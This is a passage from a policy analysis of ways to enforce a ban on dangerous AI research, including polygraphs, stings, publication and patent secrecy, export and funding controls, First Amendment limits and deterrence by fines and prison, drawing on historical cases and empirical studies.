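A second test with the same accuracy would narrow the 709 people to about eight violators and seven innocent people, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Doctors often screen patients this way, with a quick test first and a more accurate one for those who test positive. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists, points out that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. Investigators would therefore have to examine the 709 people by ordinary means.

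Real polygraphs are also much less accurate than the test in this example. The review considered 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to avoid false alarms, it would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight of the 10 spies. The table applies the same error rates to 70,000 people.

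| Test | Violators caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test above | 9 | About 700 |
| Polygraph set to catch most violators | 8 | About 11,200 |
| Polygraph set to avoid false alarms | 2 | About 270 |

Even these figures are too favorable to the polygraph, because the committee assumed higher accuracy than the research supports. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which the guilty person knew exactly what they were lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, and an honest researcher might react nervously simply because they were unsure whether a project counted as restricted.

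Liars may be able to learn to control their responses to a polygraph. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while selling secrets to Moscow. The National Research Council also cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react in ways that resemble deception. In a programme run by rival governments, foreign-born scientists might face that problem.

Polygraphs may still deter some people and prompt others to confess, but the committee found no evidence that a working polygraph produces confessions more readily than an inactive one that the subject believes is working. The benefit depends on people trusting the test, and AI researchers are unusually likely to look up its error rates.

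The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, is a useful precedent. Its first polygraph screening programme began in 1999, after a spying investigation into the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, and covered an estimated 800 employees (Cumming, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2003). The National Research Council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. Congress told the department to take that conclusion into account when revising the programme (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009).

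American law stops most private employers from using polygraphs, but exempts government agencies. Before the ban, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). AI companies would probably need a new exemption to test their staff routinely.

### Sting operations

In a sting, an undercover officer might offer a researcher a job on an illegal project, or ask a data centre's owner to rent out chips without telling the authorities.

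The FBI has already used a sting against a physicist, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, who had worked at Los Alamos. It arrested him in 2010 after he offered to help an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official develop nuclear weapons. He later pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence. The sting identified someone willing to join a weapons project, but the project did not exist, and prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela had sought his help.

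Stings could still make it harder for a covert project to hire. If researchers knew that some illegal job offers came from the police, cautious people would report every offer, including the real ones. A project that approached 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it, would have an 88% chance of being reported at least once. A state could avoid this by recruiting only people it already trusted, so stings are likely to work better against small private groups.

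Stings also create distrust among people who have done nothing wrong, since a new colleague or a generous funder might be an undercover officer. American law protects defendants whom the government talked into a crime they were not already inclined to commit, but they usually have to prove entrapment after an arrest has damaged their careers. Stings seem justified only when investigators already have evidence against a particular person or company.

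### What tighter controls did to pathogen research

Nobody has measured how monitoring would affect AI researchers, but American restrictions on dangerous pathogens offer a comparison. After somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle such pathogens. Staff who need access must submit fingerprints and pass a government security check. The law bars several groups, including fugitives and users of illegal drugs. For the most dangerous pathogens, laboratories must also assess whether staff remain suitable and put three physical barriers around the material. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval for access.

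Dias and co-authors (2010) compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws didn't cover. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015) gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
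| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

After adjusting for the rise in the control's costs, the increases are about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules probably caused only part of these increases. Governments greatly increased funding for the field after the attacks, and Morse notes that the study didn't account for a shift towards different kinds of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments. He works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, but his objections are sound.

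The total number of papers in the field rose and new scientists joined, although many soon left. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists complained most about money, paperwork and delays. According to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the army virologist Lisa Hensley said that gaining access to a high-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but that newcomers needed six to nine months by the time of the article. A delay that long would be far more disruptive in AI, where a method can become outdated in the meantime.

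No one knows whether the rules prevented any attacks. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have happened without the rules. In one survey, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, and they considered the security check the most effective part of the rules. So scientists can accept vetting when they understand the danger. But the pathogen rules protect a physical substance, and a security check can't stop an AI researcher from having an idea.

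### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

Investigating scientists can affect far more people than the investigators contact. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that in practice often pursued academics for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. The department openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against about two dozen. Officers arrested one of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. His laboratory closed, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department retired the initiative's name in early 2022.

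In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021, the known cases involved 214 scientists, 90% of whom had links to China.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the effect on life scientists in the United States. They compared 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations to each year's papers fell in both groups, partly because newer papers had had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation for total citations is:

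effect = change with Chinese co-authors − change in the comparison group

effect = −0.96 − (−0.87) = −0.09, or about 9%

After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer papers in the main medical database than they otherwise would have, and that citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was no larger at universities whose investigations had become public. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese colleagues.

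This is fairly strong evidence, though not as strong as a randomised experiment. Citations may have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists avoided citing it. China's pandemic policies may also have contributed to the later decline, and the study covers only the first three years.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more broadly. It mat 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second and moved further from its usual topics. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Changing topics seemed to limit the loss of funding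 for some scientists, but not for those of Asian descent or in sensitive fields. The study measures the combined effect of US-China tensions, so it can't isolate the effect of the investigations.

Some scientists may have received less money because they stopped applying for grants. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Of all respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

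The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Respondents cited anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations as a reason for feeling unsafe. Chinese-origin scientists were also returning to China at a rising rate before 2018, although the rise accelerated afterwards in most fields. The percentages are therefore better evidence of widespread fear than of how many scientists would leave.

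An AI research ban is meant to discourage some work, so a fall in output would not always be a failure. But people might also abandon legal research because it looked suspicious. Of the 445 respondents who planned to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A ban that required pre-registration could create the same fear unless it treated honest errors differently from deliberate concealment. Enforcers should also choose whom to monitor based on their work, never their ancestry. Chinese students earned 17% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020, and driving such researchers away could strengthen the laboratories that the United States most wanted to restrain.

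### Paying experts to do other work

Governments can also make forbidden work less attractive by offering experts other work. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the salaries of thousands of weapons scientists plummeted, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which funded and monitored civilian projects for these scientists, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

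The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that the centre's grants had reached over 12,000 scientists and engineers in five countries. Its committee called the programme "modest in cost, relatively noncontroversial, and successful". But some grants paid only for part-time work, so recipients could still spend part of their time on weapons. The centre's officials said they had never aimed to stop all such work. The committee found no evidence that the grants had funded weapons work, but it had no comparison group to show how many scientists would have gone abroad without the grants.

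Later evidence was less comforting. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in the early 2000s. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran or Syria, though considering a job is very different from taking one. Scientists with Western grants were less willing, which suggests that the money helped, but those who applied for the grants may already have been friendlier to the West.

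The programme also depended on political goodwill. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and later did. The centre moved to Kazakhstan.

Paying AI researchers would cost much more per person than paying former Soviet weapons scientists did. Grants that kept Soviet scientists from becoming "desperate", as an American scientist put it in Physics Today's *US research grants are critical to former Soviet weapons scientists*, would be too small to tempt people used to Silicon Valley salaries. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. A group of rich countries could afford that, and it would be far less intrusive than polygraphs or stings. Researchers could work on medicine or on making existing AI systems safer. The offer would not sway people who cared more about building superintelligence than about money, and officials would still need to check that the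 new projects were legal.

### When AI systems do the research

Automation weakens all of these tools. If a covert project no longer needed human experts, officials would have few people to interview, test with a polygraph or tempt with a job offer. The remaining staff might be technicians who had never published a paper on AI, so a register of former researchers would not include them.

Governments that adopt these tools should therefore give them an expiry date. A programme designed to monitor a few thousand scientists could easily outlast its usefulness, and an agency that already held the scientists' job histories and private messages might use that data for other purposes.

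## Controls on publication and research funding

Governments can control what researchers publish and who funds them, which is far less intrusive than reading their messages. Limits on publication mainly stop a discovery from spreading, so they hold back imitators more than the discoverer, who can keep using it in private.

| Control | Who decides | What it stops | How violations come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
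| Review before publication | Government reviewers, an employer or a journal | Papers, talks and code that nobody has approved | The work appears in public |
| Classification from birth | A law names the secret subjects, and an agency rules on unclear cases | Any unauthorised sharing, even of privately funded ideas | Publication, leaks, spying investigations |
| Export licences for knowledge | An export control agency | Sharing with foreigners, at home or abroad | Audits, informants, publication |
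| Withdrawal of funding | Whoever pays for the research | Projects that can't find other money | Grant reports and published papers |

These controls work only if people recognise restricted work when they produce it. Scher and colleagues propose that each government set up a secure way to report banned methods that researchers discover by accident. They suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. *Article VIII* also forbids helping banned research elsewhere, which covers a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

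### Review before publication

Scientists have sometimes censored themselves before any government asked. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important one showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor, according to a history of classification quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). German scientists made a measurement error, rejected graphite and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of.

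Withholding the paper could hardly have worked better, but the result depended on a small group of physicists and a German mistake. The silence also had a drawback, because it alerted Flyorov to the American bomb project.

Formal review often comes too late. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, but one of the scientists had already described his results at a conference. The board accepted revised versions in March 2012, and the journals published both within months.

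Reviewing AI papers would be affordable. Suppose researchers wrote 50,000 papers a year, 50 of which described a banned method. About 60 full-time reviewers could read them all, spending two hours on each. If the reviewers caught 90% of the banned papers and wrongly held up 2% of the others, they would delay about 1,000 harmless papers and let five banned ones through. The missed papers would be harder to correct for than the delays, because a delayed paper can still be published later, but a method can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

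### Ideas that are secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret by default, without an official having to classify it first. The rule covers private citizens as well as government scientists. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could build civilian reactors, and officials have since declassified a lot of information.

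In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, tested the born-secret rule by preparing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government persuaded a federal judge to block publication. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

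The leak didn't lead to hydrogen bombs in private hands, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and that takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have any. Secrecy probably made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but the difficulty of getting the fuel did much to limit their spread. Scarce hardware would limit the spread of a better training algorithm less, since its owner could test it on very few chips.

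The government also rarely prosecutes people for revealing born-secret information. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak, so agencies often prefer internal discipline. When Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of passing nuclear weapons data and other secrets to Israel, was arrested in 2008, prosecutors charged him under espionage law instead of the Atomic Energy Act. Investigators may also learn of a leak only after the information has spread. In early 2023, classified American assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated on Discord before the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who later pleaded guilty.

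A born-secret rule would be much harder to define for AI than for nuclear technology, because nuclear secrets concern a few materials and devices, while *Article VIII* could cover any large improvement in training a general-purpose model. A chatbot helping a student speed up some code might create a state secret without the student or the chatbot's developer noticing.

### What wartime patent secrecy achieved

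The best evidence on compulsory secrecy comes from the Second World War. The US Patent Office sent applications that might affect national defence to technical staff from four agencies. Any one agency could have an invention placed under a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift the order early. Inventors could not appeal and got no patent while the order lasted. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, and lifted nearly all of them in late 1945.

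Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, tested whether secrecy orders kept inventions secret during World War II by tracing 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in Google's collection of scanned books than words from ordinary patents. Their use then jumped as the orders ended. In the books, there was no such jump for words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not order kept secret.

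That is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, but not that foreign spies missed it. Other wartime secrecy rules were also ending at about the same time.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Firms with a larger share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract. About 10% of new terms from ordinary patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did. The gap had disappeared by the 1949 edition.

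Other inventors also built less on the secret work. Inventions filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and those filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, after allowing for the trend in ordinary patents. Most of the difference came from inventions filed three or four years later, after which it faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions.

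Most governments would see that as a drawback, but one trying to slow AI would want it, so the study is encouraging for supporters of research controls. The large caveat is that a secrecy order reaches only inventors who apply for a patent, and an AI company can keep an algorithm as a trade secret instead. Gross can't rule out that some wartime firms did the same.

The US government can still order that a patent application be kept secret, though Congress added a right of appeal and yearly reviews in 1951. The patent office issued 1,171 secrecy orders between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

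### Export licences for knowledge

Under American export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as a "deemed export", even if both work in the same building. Other countries have similar powers. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu studies, get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal.

The longest test of export controls on ideas involved cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. From the 1950s the United States treated encryption as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Academics began to publish powerful methods in the 1970s, and banks and later online shops needed them. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread around the world. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption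 to milder export rules in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

Secrecy within a single organisation lasted longer, but it didn't stop others from having the same idea. By 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but American academics independently published equivalent methods between 1976 and 1978.

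The Bernstein case has less legal force than its reputation suggests, though people often cite it as proof that the US Constitution protects computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. (Mark and Scher wrongly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

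The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and Bernstein won against those too. Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* notes that the court suspended its order against the new rules while the government appealed.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. According to a summary by Internet Library, the majority objected to the lack of procedural safeguards, such as deadlines for deciding applications and appeals. One judge in the majority also saw merit in the dissent.

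The victory in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* lasted less than five months. In an order dated 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May opinion and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, so no replacement ruling followed. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, but lawyers can still cite its reasoning, as they can cite the district court's.

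Two other rulings carry more weight. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but allowed the restriction because the law targeted what the program did. A government could use that reasoning against someone who posts a working training program, but that reasoning would be much less useful against a paper that explains the method in English.

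Export controls are also a poor way to keep public research secret. American rules generally exempt technology that its owner has made freely available, so a researcher who posts an AI method online usually removes it from export licensing.

### Withdrawing the money

Funding limits are the gentlest of these controls because the work stays legal and nobody has to keep anything secret. Funders can also impose them quickly. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

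The pause initially halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, who then ran the National Institutes of Health. The agency later let ten continue, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The pause shows that a funder can stop a small, specialised field while officials write better rules, but not how much risk this avoided. 21 projects are also too few for a useful statistical study.

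Limits on stem-cell funding provide better evidence. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Private donors and states could still pay for work on new ones.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early stem-cell studies. They compared American and foreign papers, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had discovered at about the same time. In simplified form, the calculation is:

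relative output = (S_US / S_foreign) / (R_US / R_foreign)

Each S is the growth in citations to the stem-cell studies, and each R is the growth in citations to the RNA interference studies. Suppose stem-cell citations doubled in the United States and quadrupled abroad, while RNA interference citations tripled in both places. The result would be 0.5, a 50% shortfall.

| Period | American shortfall in stem-cell research |
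|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Over the whole period after the announcement, American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors declined less than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-connected scientists found other money or worked with people in countries with looser rules.

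The figure for 2001 is a little suspicious. Bush announced the policy in August, and the researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after his election, but many of the 2001 papers must have come from projects that began before the election, so something else may have contributed.

In contrast, a later study by Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect on American research. It counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for RNA interference. The two results can be reconciled, because the study counted only 42 papers from the field's first five years, and a sharp early fall would hardly change a total for the whole decade.

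Embryonic stem-cell research also moved. American states provided $250 million for it in 2007, and publications became concentrated in the states that had started funding it early. American embryonic stem-cell scientists worked with colleagues from permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those from restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times for other stem-cell research.

Countries with stricter rules, many of which banned embryonic stem-cell research, fell further behind in it. From 1999 to 2010 the ten restrictive countries, including Germany and Japan, produced 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers. The permissive countries produced 54% of the embryonic papers and 43% of the others. Cultural attitudes probably explain some of this difference, but the figures suggest that a legal ban reduces a country's research more than a loss of public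 money does, and that other countries do much of the work instead.

Funding limits are less suited to AI than they were to stem cell research, because private companies pay for most frontier AI research and a typical innovation on Barnett's list would take less than $1,000 of rented computing time. A government could still have some effect by withdrawing money from academics who train students or need large clusters, but the cuts would mainly affect universities, which are already far behind the leading companies.

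### The First Amendment

American courts presume that prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would probably lead to prior restraints. Their conclusion is more believable because it is inconvenient for Scher, who is at MIRI.

The usual test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and the government lost. To block an AI paper, officials would therefore need strong evidence on four points:

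- The harm is close to certain.
- Publication itself would cause it.
- It would follow very soon.
- Nobody could undo it.

An attempt to block a paper on cheaper training would probably fail in court. Before the paper led to harm, somebody would still have to gather the chips, train a dangerous model, and lose control of it or misuse it, which could take months and give the authorities a chance to intervene. The judge in the *Progressive* case had stronger grounds for blocking publication because the hydrogen bomb was already known to work. An AI paper with exact instructions for making a deadly virus would be easier to block.

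Companies might have weaker speech protection than universities, because courts sometimes protect commercial speech less. That would make it easier to restrict publication by OpenAI or Anthropic, but not by an academic who posts the same method for free. Ratifying a treaty like MIRI's would not remove the constitutional protection, because American courts treat the Constitution as superior to treaties.

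Licensing the release of AI models has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Mark and Scher argue that a model's weights are instructions to a machine and therefore probably not protected speech, although the algorithms used to train it probably are. Even if a court treated licensing as a limit on speech, it could uphold a system that set clear standards, made decisions quickly, gave applicants access to the courts and required the government to justify any refusal. The encryption rules in the Bernstein case did not meet some of these conditions.

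A court might also ask whether the rule targets the content of speech. If it doesn't, the rule need only be closely related to an important government interest. If it does, the rule must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. For this stricter test, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent.

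*Holder* may help Mark and Scher's case less than they suggest. The Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with or directed by a terrorist group, not independent speech, and a company that publishes a model for everyone is not working with terrorists. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Mark and Scher cite, offers the government a broader argument, that text written by AI isn't protected speech at all. If courts agreed, model licences would be safer from legal challenge, but papers by human researchers would still have full protection.

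Requiring a company to get a license before a release doesn't stop research inside the company. Requiring a license for large training runs would come closer to stopping it, and would probably raise fewer free-speech problems than banning papers, much as a law can forbid making nerve gas without banning chemistry textbooks.

Congress would have to authorise any of these schemes clearly and let the agency move faster than usual. An important federal regulation can take 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, or 240 days in all, not counting the time to write it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall more than threefold while officials updated a threshold.

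### How well these controls would fit AI

Much AI research first appears as preprints, papers that authors post online before any journal has reviewed them. Preprint sites check whether a paper is on topic, not whether its method is dangerous, and readers can copy a paper within minutes of its posting. A government could require these sites to wait for approval before posting a paper, but authors could post the same file on a foreign site or a personal page.

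When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method. Compulsory review would change little at companies this secretive, but it would change a lot at universities and at companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes detailed papers. Reviewing their papers could still matter, because the public papers on Barnett's list helped developers build two leading open models.

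Secrecy can weaken enforcement, because inspectors could learn less from published papers. Outside safety researchers would also lose access to methods they need to study. Secrecy may also help the leading companies. Gross points out that large firms that are good at keeping secrets can benefit from compulsory secrecy if it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.

Engineers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can move directly from one AI laboratory to another. Trade-secret law forbids taking files or using confidential methods, but it is hard to prove that an engineer's judgement about which experiments to try came from a former employer. Many of these engineers are foreign citizens, so strict deemed-export rules could require a licence for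 ordinary conversations within a team.

Scher's low ranking for securing existing algorithms and data seems right for anything thousands of people already know. A new method known to 20 people is easier to protect, but perhaps not for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and programming tests, and published its training method.

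## Fines, prison, shutdown orders and sanctions

Detecting a violation achieves little unless a penalty follows. Penalties are meant to deter violations, and the usual way to judge whether they will comes from the economist Gary Becker.

### When breaking the rules pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from spending their time and money some other way. In its simplest form, a violation pays when:

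G > p × F

G is the gain from the violation, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the violator, and F is the penalty.

A hypothetical AI company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion would pay €1.5 billion if fined 3% of turnover, the highest percentage that the EU's AI Act allows for providers of general-purpose models. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected fine is only €150 million, so the company can expect a large net gain from a banned training method that saves it €1 billion.

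| Gain from the violation | Chance of punishment needed for a €1.5 billion fine to deter | Fine needed if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 7% | €1 billion (2% of turnover) |
| €1 billion | 67% | €10 billion (20% of turnover) |
| €10 billion | Even 100% is not enough | €100 billion (twice turnover) |

In the last row, the fine would not deter violations even if the authorities caught every violator, because the violation is worth €10 billion and the fine is only €1.5 billion. Raising the fine has limits, because few companies could pay twice their yearly turnover.

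Taking away the gain helps more. If a company that gets caught also loses the gain, the violation is profitable only when (1 − p) × G > p × F. The chance of punishment needed to deter it then falls from 67% to 40% for the €1 billion gain, and to 87% for the €10 billion gain. However, a regulator can't fully take away an algorithm, because the people who know it will still remember it.

Price-fixing cartels give a rough idea of how often secret violations inside legal companies are discovered. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that American authorities had a 13% to 17% chance of catching a cartel in a given year. The true figure is probably lower, because their sample contained only cartels that were caught. At 15% a year, a violation that lasted three years would have a 39% chance of being detected, and our company's expected fine would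 be about €580 million.

Fines can also arrive very late. The European Commission began investigating Google's shopping search in November 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in June 2017, and won the final appeal in September 2024. The fine took more than six years to arrive, longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of one year. Legislators may find the first option tempting because legislating longer sentences is easier than paying for investigators.

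Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The chapter draws on his 2013 review of the research, and he relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

In a randomised experiment, the threat of even a short time in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect. People who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar offenders who did not, though the sentences probably cost far more than they were worth. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two other studies found no convincing drop in offending when young people became old enough for adult courts, where punishments are harsher.

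Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little or nothing. On that evidence, the 20-year maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill might deter hardly anyone whom a five-year sentence would not, and the money would be better spent on finding violators.

AI researchers plan further ahead than most of the people in these studies and have more to lose, so they may give more weight to a long sentence. They may also fear arrest itself more. Nagin points out that losing one's job and standing can be worse than the legal penalty, and these losses can follow an arrest whatever the court decides. That strengthens deterrence, but it also makes mistaken arrests more harmful.

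### What penalties do to companies

The evidence on companies is less clear. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections and punishments. Punishments tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The studies that found an effect were also the less rigorous ones, which weakens the evidence. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that only combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies.

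The evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills cut the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills saw that the regulator was willing to punish. An extra fine improved compliance much more than an extra inspection did, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the wider research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and found that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations.

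These results fit Nagin's better than they first appear to. American mills have to measure and report their own discharges, so the regulator usually knew about violations already, but the mills didn't know whether it would act. An AI regulator could probably get a similar effect by promptly fining the first declared company that filed a late or incomplete report. The fine would do much less to deter research that the regulator couldn't see.

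### Violators who don't fit the model

Some companies think they are in a race for a prize far larger than any fine. If our invented company believes that a banned project has a 5% chance of earning it €1 trillion, the expected gain is €50 billion. It may also think that a winner would be too powerful for any regulator to punish, or that if it stops, a more reckless rival will win. Such a company would see obeying the law as dangerous. Enforcement works better against such companies if it visibly restrains their rivals too, because then they lose less by complying.

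A fine of €15 million would bankrupt a start-up that has €5 million, and a fine of €500 million would do no more. The founders could then start again under another name, so a law that relied only on company fines would barely affect them.

Ideological violators may be willing to go to prison for doing what they think is right, and a harsh sentence could win them sympathy. But they still need chips, money and colleagues. Penalties for helping them could deter landlords, investors and companies that rent out chips, who have no wish to go to prison for a cause.

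Governments are the hardest case, since no court can imprison a state and a powerful one can ignore a fine.

### Prison and professional bans

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The authorities also banned him for life from working in assisted reproduction. He left prison in 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy. The punishment moved him to another field, but his case was easy to prosecute because he had publicly announced the births.

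Prison can also slow a project directly by removing someone it needs. This matters more in a field with a few hundred leading experts than in ordinary crime, where others quickly take an offender's place. It would matter less once AI systems could do the experts' work.

A professional ban is far less intrusive than prison because it leaves people free to earn a living elsewhere. A regulator could bar offenders from working for AI companies or renting large computing clusters, much as medical boards bar doctors from practicing. Legitimate employers would check the list of banned people, but a covert project would ignore the ban and might even recruit from the list.

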